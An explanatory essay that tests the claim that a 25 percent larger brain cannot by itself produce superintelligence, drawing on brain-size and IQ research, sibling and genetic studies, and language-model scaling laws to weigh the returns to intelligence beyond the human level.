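# Larger brains, human differences in intelligence, and the returns to intelligence beyond the human level

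## The claim about a 25 percent larger brain

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Most writing on the subject concerns machines, and much of it goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

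Good had sketched the same process three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that the main difficulty would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would then produce that of a baby Newton or better. In a note to the article, he considered the objection that a brain above a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise, which would explain why people are not much more intelligent. He preferred more mundane explanations, such as that the human head may already be about as large as it can be without making the body top-heavy.

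Half a century later, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to turn Good's idea into a question about returns on investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much a mind would gain by using the results of its own thinking to make larger, faster or better designed minds. He believes the gains would be large. He sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement in the brains of human ancestors took ten times as long as the one before. He also thinks human thinking leaves much room for improvement, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. And a machine, unlike a person, could rewrite its own algorithms.

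While arguing for large returns to intelligence, Yudkowsky concedes that it is "not possible that a 25% larger brain automatically yields superintelligence", because people's brains already differ in size by that much. This limits the gains from size but doesn't change his general conclusion. He expects better algorithms to contribute more than extra hardware, and he admits that he knows relatively little about size as a kind of investment.

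### The inference and its limits

Written out in full, with the average human brain as the point of comparison, the argument runs as follows.

1. If a brain 25 percent larger than average were enough by itself for superintelligence, everyone with such a brain would be superintelligent.
2. Some people have brains 25 percent larger than average.
3. None of these people is superintelligent.
4. Therefore a brain 25 percent larger than average is not enough by itself for superintelligence.

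The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is true because of what "automatically" means. The premise that no large-brained person is superintelligent is nearly true by definition, since a superintelligence would have to exceed the best humans. Only the premise that people with such brains exist needs measurement, and Yudkowsky gives no figure for it. He also does not say what the brain is 25 percent larger than. The natural reading is the average, because a brain 25 percent larger than the largest on record would be outside the existing range, and the argument would not apply to it.

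One large-brained person of ordinary ability is enough to refute the claim that a large brain is sufficient for exceptional ability. This is true even if illness, poor schooling or some quirk of development held that person back, because a sufficient cause would work despite such things. But the example refutes only the claim of sufficiency. The existence of ordinary people with large heads would be poor evidence about what would happen if an engineer could enlarge an outstanding mathematician's brain by a quarter while keeping all its other qualities intact.

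The effect of much larger increases is also unknown, because no healthy adult has a brain two or four times the average size. Yudkowsky points out that difficult childbirth would be enough to explain why nobody has a triple-sized head, even if such heads did produce superintelligence. He doubts, however, that present head sizes are already at the limit set by childbirth. A remark on the economics site Econlib, in a discussion of Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson, applies the same reasoning to machines: ability varies with brain size among people, and ten times as many neurons would be far outside anything observed so far. This is a reason to expect some effect, but it doesn't indicate how large.

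The argument also gives no reason to doubt that a better design of the same size could be more intelligent. A brain or a computer program can do more with the same resources if its method improves, and comparing people by brain volume does not account for the method.

Combining greater size with better design matters most for Yudkowsky's broader case, because he thinks each makes the other more valuable. He gives the example of an innovation that costs $1 million and improves all of a company's processes by 1 percent, which would be a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million but an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, a better algorithm is more useful on a large computer than on a small one, and extra computing power is more useful to a program that uses it well. An increase in size that achieved little with one design might therefore achieve a lot with another.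 Yudkowsky sees very little way to put a number on this effect.

### The von Neumann remark

Just before the sentence about the 25 percent larger brain, Yudkowsky uses the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann to mark the upper end of human ability, because of his reputation as the smartest person who ever lived. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's might indicate "a species superior to that of man". Yudkowsky observes that von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size, although his scientific productivity was well over twice that of an average person of his time.

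Yudkowsky thinks it much more likely that factors other than brain size can greatly raise scientific productivity than that a small increase in size brings an enormous return. People with large brains and ordinary abilities show that a moderate increase in size is not enough for superintelligence, and von Neumann's case suggests that the highest human achievement does not require a doubling of brain size.

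The remark is weaker than the argument about the 25 percent. It relies on an impression of von Neumann's head rather than a measurement of his brain, and on one man whom Yudkowsky chose because he was extreme. It also compares brain size with scientific output, which depends on training, colleagues, health and the state of the field as well as on ability, so a very large gap in output could come from a much smaller gap in ability. And "other factors" covers both the wiring of the brain and a good education. An engineer might hope to improve on the wiring, but any capable machine would also need an education.

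### What the measurements can express

The evidence on these matters comes largely from mental tests, and the spread of scores is usually measured in standard deviations. If the women of a town average 165 centimetres in height with a standard deviation of 6, and their heights follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are between 159 and 171 centimetres tall.

An IQ score measures only how well a person does on a test relative to other people. Test makers give the same questions to a large sample of people, rank them by the number of correct answers, and convert each rank into a score on a scale with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. Someone who does better than about 84 percent of the sample receives 115, and someone who does better than about 98 percent receives 130.

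For this reason "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on the IQ scale. If two people score 70 and 140, the second score is twice the first. But IQ could just as well be reported on a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The first person, who is two standard deviations below the mean, would then score 300, and the second, who is about 2.67 above it, would score 767. The ratio would be more than two and a half, although the two people have not changed. A sack that is twice as heavy as another in kilograms is also twice as heavy in pounds because both scales start from a true zero, but IQ has no zero that corresponds to an absence of intelligence. The step from 100 to 115 also may not represent the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145.

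The scale also stops being useful at very high scores. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion scores 190, and a score of 250 would be too rare to occur in any human population. Superintelligence therefore has to be described by what a mind can do. Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to bring about preferred outcomes in many fields without wasting computation. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. This definition avoids the ranking problem, but it has no agreed unit.

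Correlation describes how closely two quantities go together across a group, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If two traits correlate at 0.3, people who are two standard deviations above average in one are typically about 0.6 standard deviations above average in the other. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at around 0.3, and warns that childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could account for part of it. Taken at face value, his figure would give people with brains two standard deviations above average in size a mean IQ of about 109, with wide variation around it. Most of them would be far from genius, so the idea that a slightly larger brain automatically produces a leap in intelligence looks weak.

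Scores on different mental tests also correlate positively. People with large vocabularies tend to do better than average at mental arithmetic and at completing visual patterns, although the three tasks look different. Psychologists use the letter *g* for the common factor that accounts for these correlations. This factor summarises how people differ, and it may not describe machines, because a machine could be superb at arithmetic and hopeless at everything else.

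Economists distinguish between marginal and cumulative returns. Suppose a shop's first advertisement brings in 12 new customers, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. The marginal return on the fourth is 3 customers, and the cumulative return on all four is 25. Marginal returns are diminishing, but the total keeps rising. Whether the total has a ceiling depends on how fast the marginal returns fall. If the *n*th advertisement always brought in 12 divided by *n*, the total would eventually pass any number, given enough potential customers. If each brought in half as many as the one before (12, 6, 3, 1.5), the total would never reach 24. Evidence from living people bears mainly on the marginal return, which is what a little more brain tissue adds near the present size and with the present design. A small marginal return does not settle how large the cumulative return on a fourfold increase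 would be.

### From brain size to an intelligence explosion

The argument from a larger brain to Good's intelligence explosion has four separate steps. More brain tissue, or more computing power, has to produce more ability. More ability has to produce more achievement, such as discoveries or working inventions. That achievement has to include faster AI research. The faster research then has to produce further gains in ability, so that the cycle repeats.

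The 25 percent claim concerns only the link from size to ability. The process could continue despite a weak return to size, because ability can also rise through better design. A strong return would not be enough to start it, since experiments might take a very able machine just as long as before, or the easy discoveries might already have been made.

Good took for granted that research would lead to further gains in ability. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, states this assumption as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Calling two increases equal requires a unit of intelligence, which IQ does not provide.

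Yudkowsky illustrates what is at stake with the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, though he says he is not arguing from analogy. The pile's behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. With *k* at 0.5, a hundred neutrons lead to fifty more, then twenty-five, and the reaction dies away after about two hundred in all. In Chicago *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. For intelligence, the corresponding number would be the size of the further gain in ability that each gain makes possible through research.

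## What brain size predicts among living people

Researchers have scanned the brains of tens of thousands of volunteers and given many of them mental tests. These data can show whether some people have brains 25 percent larger than average, as Yudkowsky assumes, and how such people tend to score.

### How much brain size varies

Researchers once had to estimate the size of a living person's brain from the outside of the head, but magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) lets them measure it directly. The scanner produces a three-dimensional image made of small cubes, which in recent studies are about one millimetre along each edge. Software removes the skull from the image and sorts the remaining cubes into grey matter (mostly nerve cell bodies), white matter (mostly the fibres between them) and cerebrospinal fluid. Total brain volume is the grey and white matter together. Some researchers instead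 report intracranial volume, which also includes the fluid.

Many of the best figures come from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people in Britain. Ritchie, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain*, analysed scans of 5,216 participants aged 44 to 77. Mean brain volume was 1,116 cubic centimetres for women, with a standard deviation of 90, and 1,234 for men, with a standard deviation of 98. The standard deviation is therefore about 8 percent of the mean within each sex. The percentage is higher when men and women are combined. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019), which had about 20,000 usable scans, reports a mean of 1,168 cubic centimetres and a standard deviation of 111, or 9.5 percent. *The Developmental Basis of Quantitative Craniofacial Variation in Humans and Mice* gives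 10.2 percent for a different human sample, so 10 percent is a fair round number.

Some of this spread is due to age. According to *Relationship between cardiac index and brain volume in the UK Biobank* (2026), participants' brains are smaller by nearly 6 cubic centimetres for each additional year of age. Their ages have a standard deviation of about seven and a half years, so age would account for roughly 15 percent of the variance in volume, and the spread among people of the same age is a little narrower.

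If the standard deviation is 10 percent of the mean, a brain 25 percent above the mean is 2.5 standard deviations above it. On a bell curve, about one person in 160 has a brain at least that large. With the Biobank figure of 9.5 percent, the proportion falls to about one in 230. A brain 25 percent larger than the average for one's own sex is rarer still. It is about 3.1 standard deviations above that average, and only about one person in 1,100 has a brain at least that large, or about 45,000 people in a country with 50 million adults.

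Brain sizes may not follow a bell curve exactly at the extremes, but the observed range supports the same conclusion. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, a comparative review, reports a gap of about 800 grams between the smallest and largest human brains, with a mean of about 1,300 grams. If the two extremes are equally far from the mean, the largest brain is about 30 percent above it. Yudkowsky's premise is therefore correct, although a brain 25 percent larger than the mean is near the top of the range.

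### Estimates of the correlation with intelligence

The first MRI study of brain size and IQ in healthy adults, published in 1991, included 20 men and 20 women. The correlation was 0.51 among the men and 0.33 among the women. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two traits have in common, which was about a quarter for the men. Later studies mostly found weaker correlations.

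A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a weighted average, usually giving larger studies more weight. Michael McDaniel published the first meta-analysis of brain size and intelligence in 2005. It covered 1,530 people and found a correlation of 0.33. Yudkowsky gives no reference for his figure of around 0.3, but it agrees with McDaniel's. In 2015 the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and his colleagues combined 120 samples with 6,778 people and found a correlation of 0.24. The group's later paper, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), combined 194 samples with nearly 27,000 people and again found 0.24.

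Small studies and selective publication explain part of the fall. In a sample of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true correlation is 0.24, a study of that size can get a significant result only by overestimating the correlation, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Estimates should therefore fall as larger studies appear. Pietschnig and colleagues found that the published results were somewhat inflated and that later studies tended to report weaker correlations than earlier ones.

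The rest has more to do with method. McDaniel included only healthy people, whereas about a third of the samples in the 2022 analysis consisted of patients, in whom the correlation was weaker. McDaniel also adjusted for samples with an unusually narrow spread of ability, such as groups of university students, because a correlation looks weaker when everyone in a sample is fairly similar. Pietschnig's group did not make this adjustment in its 2015 estimate. The group also entered a correlation of zero for 30 of its 454 results, where a paper called the result non-significant without giving a number and its authors did not reply to a request for one. This is standard practice, but it probably lowers the average slightly, since some of the missing correlations were likely positive.

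Two other psychologists, Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates, reanalysed the 2015 data using only 32 samples of healthy adults. They found a correlation of 0.31 and argued that it would be about 0.40 with very good intelligence tests. Pietschnig's group objected that they had used only about a fifth of the available evidence and had chosen just one of many defensible ways to analyse it. To show how much these choices matter, the group ran its own analysis in 432 ways, varying the people included, the test quality required and the statistical method. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26.

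A single large study can avoid many of these problems. Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, Philipp Koellinger of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and their colleagues used UK Biobank data on about 13,600 people and registered their analysis plan in advance, so that they could not drop an unwelcome result. They controlled for sex, age, height, socioeconomic status and genetic ancestry. The correlation between brain size and test performance was 0.19. Baillie (2018), in *Bigger brains are smarter, but not by much*, reports that brain size explained about 2 percent of the differences in test performance. A correlation of 0.19 alone would explain 3.6 percent, so the lower figure presumably counts only what brain size adds to the other predictors.

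However, they measured ability with a weak test, which gave people two minutes to answer as many of 13 verbal and numerical questions as they could. Scores on such a short test depend a good deal on luck and momentary inattention as well as ability, and because luck is unrelated to brain volume, it weakens the correlation. Some Biobank participants had also taken three other tests, which involved completing visual patterns, matching symbols to digits, and connecting numbers and letters in alternating order. Cox and colleagues estimated *g* from all four tests and found that it correlated with brain volume at 0.276, with a margin of error of about 0.024 either way.

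Recent work has not changed the estimate much. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, put the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.25 and know of no other bodily measurement that correlates with IQ as strongly. The best estimate for ordinary tests seems to be in the mid-0.20s. The case for 0.40 depends on how much one trusts the corrections for imperfect tests, and 0.10 comes from an extreme choice of data and method.

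### Converting 25 percent into IQ points

If brain size and IQ have a correlation of 0.24, a person whose brain size is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean has an expected IQ 0.6 standard deviations, or 9 points, above the mean. This assumes that the relation is linear throughout the human range.

The result depends more on the correlation than on the exact spread of brain sizes. The last column of the table compares people with others of their own sex. Within each sex, the standard deviation of brain size is about 8 percent of the mean.

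| Correlation | Basis | Expected IQ if SD is 10% | Expected IQ if SD is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest of the 432 analyses | 104 | 105 |
| 0.24 | Main result of the 2022 meta-analysis | 109 | 111 |
| 0.276 | UK Biobank, four tests | 110 | 113 |
| 0.40 | Proposed value for very good tests | 115 | 119 |

Even the highest figure in the table is an ordinary score for a university student. Individuals also vary widely around these averages. With a correlation of 0.24, the IQs of people with brains that large would have a standard deviation of 14.6, compared with 15 in the general population, and more than a quarter of them would score below 100.

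The advantage is more visible at the top of the scale. About 7 percent of people with a brain 25 percent larger than average would score above 130, compared with about 2 percent of everyone. They would be about five times as likely as other people to score above 145, but because such large brains are rare, they would make up less than one in twenty of the people who score that high.

Albert Einstein often comes up as a counterexample. Lechtenberg, in *Ask a Neuroscientist*, a column by Stanford graduate students, remarks that Einstein's brain was of average size and that he would not have stood out if size determined intelligence. His case refutes the idea that genius requires a large brain, but it is compatible with a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and intelligence. With that correlation, someone four standard deviations above average in intelligence would be expected to have a brain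 only about 10 percent larger than average, and around one in six people at that level would have a brain of average size or smaller.

Nave's team also found that an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume was associated with less than five additional months of education. At that rate, a brain 25 percent larger than the Biobank average, or about 290 cubic centimetres larger, would correspond to less than 15 additional months.

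### Why enlarging a brain might have a different effect

If all we know about a person is that her brain is 25 percent larger than average, 109 is a reasonable guess at her IQ. But she would not necessarily have scored 100 with an average-sized brain, because whatever made her brain larger may also have affected her score in some other way.

Body size might explain the correlation between brain size and intelligence. Tall people tend to have larger brains and do slightly better on mental tests, perhaps because good childhood conditions favour both. Nave and Koellinger still found a correlation after controlling for height and socioeconomic status, so these cannot be the whole explanation. But researchers can control only for what they have measured. Nave gives the example of parenting. If people with larger brains also happened to be better parents, their children would inherit the larger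 brains and benefit from the parenting, so larger brains would appear to raise intelligence even if they had no effect on it.

Ageing can also produce a correlation between brain size and ability, because diseases that destroy brain tissue can lower test scores. That correlation has nothing to do with how large the brain originally grew. *Plasma metabolites in early adulthood are associated with midlife cognitive performance* (2026) reports that smaller brains went with lower scores among middle-aged Americans, and it treats brain volume as a measure of accumulated tissue loss. Cox and colleagues found that several measures of brain structure together accounted for 13.6 percent of the differences in *g* among their older participants but only 5.4 percent among the middle-aged. Tissue loss cannot explain everything, because the correlation also appears in children and young adults. But where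 it does explain the correlation, the results show the harm of losing tissue and are little guide to what adding tissue to a healthy brain would do.

Comparing men and women shows that a given difference in brain size does not always go with the same difference in ability. In the sample that Ritchie and colleagues studied, men's brains were larger by 1.41 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.24, that difference would predict a male advantage of about 5 IQ points. The men did score slightly higher on the short Biobank test, by 0.18 standard deviations, and brain volume accounted for most of this gap in a statistical model. But research on intelligence more generally finds little or no average difference between the sexes. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, think that other features of brain structure and connectivity probably make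 up for the difference in size. For example, women have a thicker cortex over much of the brain.

Researchers also disagree about whether size predicts ability equally well in both sexes. Cox and colleagues found no difference in UK Biobank. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* (2022) reports a significant correlation among women in every group studied, but no significant one among men in two of them.

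Volume is also an indirect measure of what a brain contains. It includes supporting cells, fibres and blood vessels as well as neurons, and two brains of the same volume can have different numbers of neurons. In *Brain Size and Intelligence*, part of a neuroscience textbook, Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001) compare using brain weight to judge intelligence with using body weight to judge athletic ability. Weight helps a sumo wrestler but is a poor guide to the ability of a gymnast or a table tennis player. The correlation between brain size and general ability is well established, so the analogy goes too far if it suggests that size is irrelevant, but it is a good reason to doubt that volume itself explains the correlation.

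### Evidence from siblings and genes

Comparing siblings can test some of these alternatives. Siblings usually share a home, parents and much of their diet, so if larger brains only reflected more favourable families, the sibling with the larger brain would have no advantage in IQ.

Sibling comparisons also deal with a correlation that marriage patterns could produce. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large brains, then after some generations genes for high intelligence and genes for large brains would often occur in the same families, even if brain size had no effect on intelligence. Within a family, however, each child inherits one of a parent's two versions of each gene at random. A child who inherits a version that enlarges the brain is therefore no more likely than a sibling who doesn't to inherit a version of a gene far away in the genome that raises intelligence.

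The early results were negative. In *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability*, Schoenemann and colleagues (2000) compared 36 pairs of siblings and found no tendency for the one with the larger brain to have greater general ability. But with 36 pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would usually miss a true correlation of 0.2.

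*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used far more data. Among 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study that includes many twins and siblings, the correlation within families was 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. In a Minnesota study of 2,698 people, which had only head circumference, the correlation was 0.19. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. They are somewhat lower than the correlations in the general population, which suggests that differences between families explain part of the usual figure but not most of it. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.18 would mean that a 25 percent larger brain adds about 7 IQ points.

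Siblings still differ in ways that could affect both brain size and IQ. For example, one may have had a difficult birth or a serious childhood illness. The same team therefore turned to genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of very many people to find genetic variants associated with small differences in a trait. If brain size affects intelligence, a variant that makes brains larger should also raise intelligence. But a variant that raises intelligence need not make brains larger, because it could work in some other way, such as by improving the connections between neurons.

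Lee and Morris report that all 24 of the places in the genome with the clearest links to brain volume affected intelligence and brain volume in the same direction. If the directions were random, this would happen about once in 17 million trials. Of the 243 places with the clearest links to intelligence, only 62 percent did so. This imbalance is what one would expect if brain size is one of many causes of intelligence.

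Lee and colleagues found a similar imbalance between brain size and years of education. Geneticists often use education as a substitute for intelligence because they have data on it for many more people, but it is an imperfect substitute, since staying at school also depends on persistence and money. The genetic influences on brain size and education correlated at 0.41. The team estimated the extent to which the influences on brain size carried over to education at 0.72, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

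Other researchers have used Mendelian randomization, which treats gene variants for brain size as a lottery that gives some people slightly larger brains than others. In *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* (2023), an increase of one standard deviation in intracranial volume raised cognitive ability by an estimated 0.22 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 0.33, which is close to the ordinary correlation between the two. The paper also found that cognitive ability affects brain structure, so the influence may run both ways. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* (2021) links genes for a larger head in infancy to better performance on intelligence tests. It finds no such link for birth weight or length, which makes general bodily growth a less likely explanation.

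Lee and Morris call the association between brain volume and intelligence "probably causal", but they also note that as larger studies add more gene variants, the variants' effects on brain size agree less well with their effects on intelligence. If extra volume always helped, the newly discovered variants that enlarge the brain should raise intelligence too. They suggest that volume may be a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the importance of particular regions. In 11,289 people, it found the strongest link to intelligence in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, where a larger surface area predicted higher scores.

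### Larger increases and added tissue

Yudkowsky's inference holds for natural variation in brain size. Some people have brains 25 percent larger than average, and their IQs average perhaps 7 to 11 points above the mean. Even if brain size causes all of that difference, it is far too small to amount to superintelligence.

The same data are a poor guide to a brain four times the normal size. Such a brain would be 300 percent, or 30 standard deviations, above the mean, and a correlation of 0.24 would then imply an IQ of 208. That number has no real meaning, because it extends a line fitted to brains within about 30 percent of the average to a brain ten times further from it, and because the IQ scale is no longer useful at such scores. The benefits of size might tail off well before that point, for instance because signals would take longer to cross a larger brain. They might also increase,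 if a much larger brain could hold kinds of thought that do not fit into a smaller one.

An engineer adding brain tissue could also choose where to put it. A naturally large brain is mostly a scaled-up version of an ordinary one, and much of the extra volume may contribute little to intelligence. If intelligence depends mainly on the number of neurons in a few critical regions, adding working neurons there might raise it more per cubic centimetre than the natural correlation indicates. The gain could also be smaller, because a naturally large brain develops together with its connections and blood supply, while tissue added later would have to be integrated into a brain that had grown without it.

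## Why people with similar brains differ so much

Brain size accounts for only about 6 percent of the differences in IQ among people, so other causes must account for the rest. Whatever made von Neumann more capable than an average person might also be able to produce a mind far more capable than his, or it might stop producing gains just above his level.

The blog post *Scaling laws vs individual differences* compares brains with artificial neural networks. A network has to grow many times larger before its errors fall much. If brains work the same way, people whose brains differ in size by 10 or 20 percent should have almost the same ability. Yet some of them invent new technology and others struggle with simple logic puzzles. Savants can calculate or remember extraordinarily well, although their brains are probably built much like anyone else's. The post offers four tentative explanations,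 and readers suggested others in the comments.

### What a larger network gains

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they correspond roughly to the strengths of the connections between neurons. Researchers measure its errors by the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

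loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can always know the next word. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited training data. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

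If the data stay the same, making the network 25 percent larger divides the size-dependent term by 1.25^0.34, or about 1.08, which reduces it by about 7 percent. Doubling the network reduces the term by 21 percent, and quadrupling it by 38 percent. Halving the term takes a network nearly eight times as large.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, but the effect of size barely changed. They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. In their version, b rises to 0.37 and E to 1.82, but a moves only to 0.348, with a standard error of 0.02. The last column of the table applies their formula to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

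| Increase in parameters | Cut in size-dependent loss, a = 0.34 | Cut in size-dependent loss, a = 0.348 | Cut in Chinchilla's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 7.3% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| Doubling | 21.0% | 21.4% | 0.9% |
| Quadrupling | 37.6% | 38.3% | 1.6% |

The exponent also depends on how researchers count parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the 2022 paper allowed three different counts, which disagreed by up to 15.2 percent, and found that the choice made no meaningful difference. But when they added or subtracted a fixed number from every network's parameter count, the exponent ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. Across that range, a 25 percent larger network would cut the size-dependent term by 4 to 10 percent. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes an earlier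 disagreement about scaling largely to such differences in counting and to the use of very small networks. The formula is still used, for example in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026).

These experiments isolate the effect of size much better than any comparison of people. An engineer can train the same design at two sizes on the same text, whereas two people differ in genes, health, upbringing and interests as well as brain size. The scaling law therefore describes what size alone might contribute, and the remaining explanations cover the other differences.

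### How small errors add up in long tasks

A small reduction in error may make a large difference to what a mind can accomplish. The loss is an average over many predictions, most of them easy, but a single mistake can ruin a mathematical proof or the design of an engine. The post suggests that human brains may have reached a level of error where each slight improvement makes many more tasks possible.

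Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple model of this effect. If a system gets each step right with probability p and can never correct a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task that it can complete with success rate s then has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a success rate of 50 percent, a system that gets 99 percent of steps right can manage 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right can manage 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the task ten times as long.

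But the number of errors has also fallen by a factor of ten. At high accuracy, the length of the tasks a system can complete is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate, so cutting errors by 7 percent lengthens them by only about 8 percent. Differences in error rate have a larger effect on success at tasks of a fixed length. A system that makes errors on 2 percent of steps completes a 100-step task 13 percent of the time, while one that makes errors on 1 percent of steps completes it 37 percent of the time. But if errors on single steps followed the size-dependent loss, halving them would take a network almost eight times as large, and the brains of healthy adults don't differ in size by that much.

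Sinha and colleagues also gave language models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably longer than smaller ones, and the gains from size did not seem to diminish. Models also became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. This would widen the gap between an accurate system and a slightly less accurate one, although models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

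Something other than brain size must produce most of the variation in human intelligence, because the correlation between the two is only 0.24. Long tasks may magnify this variation, but magnification leaves people in the same order. If it acted only on differences produced by brain size, people with larger brains would almost always be more able, and the correlation would be much stronger.

If the idea is right, intelligence could rise well above that of the best humans. The post's author speculates that the number of solvable tasks could grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A 25 percent larger network would then solve 25 percent more tasks, even though its size-dependent loss fell by only 7 percent. Above the human level, ability would keep growing steadily with size, without a sudden jump.

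### Whether the differences only look large

Human differences may also look large because people usually compare humans with other humans. Almost everyone can recognise a friend in a crowd, follow a conversation and cross a busy road, and nobody can factor a 200-digit number in their head. Test makers leave out questions that everyone or no one can answer, because these do not help rank people. IQ tests therefore cover only the range of difficulty in which people differ.

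The post's author thinks this is part of the answer but not all of it, because human differences extend to useful abilities such as making technological advances. That shows the differences matter, but even small differences can matter a great deal. One centimetre of height, for example, may decide whether someone can reach a shelf. IQ scores cannot measure how large the differences are, because they only rank people. A better measure would have to come from outside the human population, such as the time machines take to progress from weak human performance to the best.

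If the whole human range of intelligence is narrow, a mind that exceeded the best humans by an equally narrow margin might seem as far above them as they are above an average person. But we can't infer from this how hard it would be to build such a mind, or how much further improvement could go.

### Harmful mutations

People might also differ in intelligence because their brains have much the same design but different amounts of damage. Every child carries some mutations that neither parent had. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, because a random change to something that works, such as an engine, is more likely to harm it than to improve it. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* (2013) applies this to intelligence, on the grounds that brain development depends on a great many genes working together and is easily disturbed.

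Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but slowly if each does little damage. Suppose that new mutations damage one in every 100,000 copies of a gene per generation, and that people who carry a damaged copy have 1 percent fewer children. Damaged copies accumulate until selection removes them as fast as new ones appear, which happens when about one copy in 1,000 is damaged. If carriers have only 0.1 percent fewer children, the proportion is about one in 100. Geneticists call this equilibrium mutation-selection balance. When thousands of genes affect a trait, everyone carries some damage (a "mutation load"), and the many small effects add up so that the trait roughly follows a bell curve across the population.

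The early genetic evidence was mixed. Yeo, Gangestad and colleagues reported in *Rare Copy Number Deletions Predict Individual Variation in Intelligence* (2011) that rare deletions, in which a stretch of DNA is missing, predicted intelligence in 202 adults. *Genetic Copy Number Variation and General Cognitive Ability* (2012) found no significant link in over 3,000 older people between intelligence and the number of long stretches of missing or duplicated DNA, their total length, or the number of genes they disrupted. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* (2014) examined more than 36,000 rare variants in protein-coding DNA in each of two groups and found that the number a person carried was unrelated to intelligence in childhood or old age.

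These negative results are evidence against the idea that every rare variant does a little harm. They are weaker evidence against mutation load in general, because a raw count weights harmless and damaging variants equally, and the 2014 study's method also missed many rare variants.

Studies of variants likely to be harmful found clearer effects. *What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?* (2016) describes an analysis of 152,728 UK Biobank participants by Kendall and colleagues. The analysis compared most participants with 1,087 people who had missing or duplicated DNA of a kind linked to schizophrenia, and with 484 who had a kind linked to other disorders of brain development. The carriers did worse on all 14 cognitive measures, and nine of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But carriers made up only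 about 1 percent of the sample, so these variants can explain little of the variation in the population.

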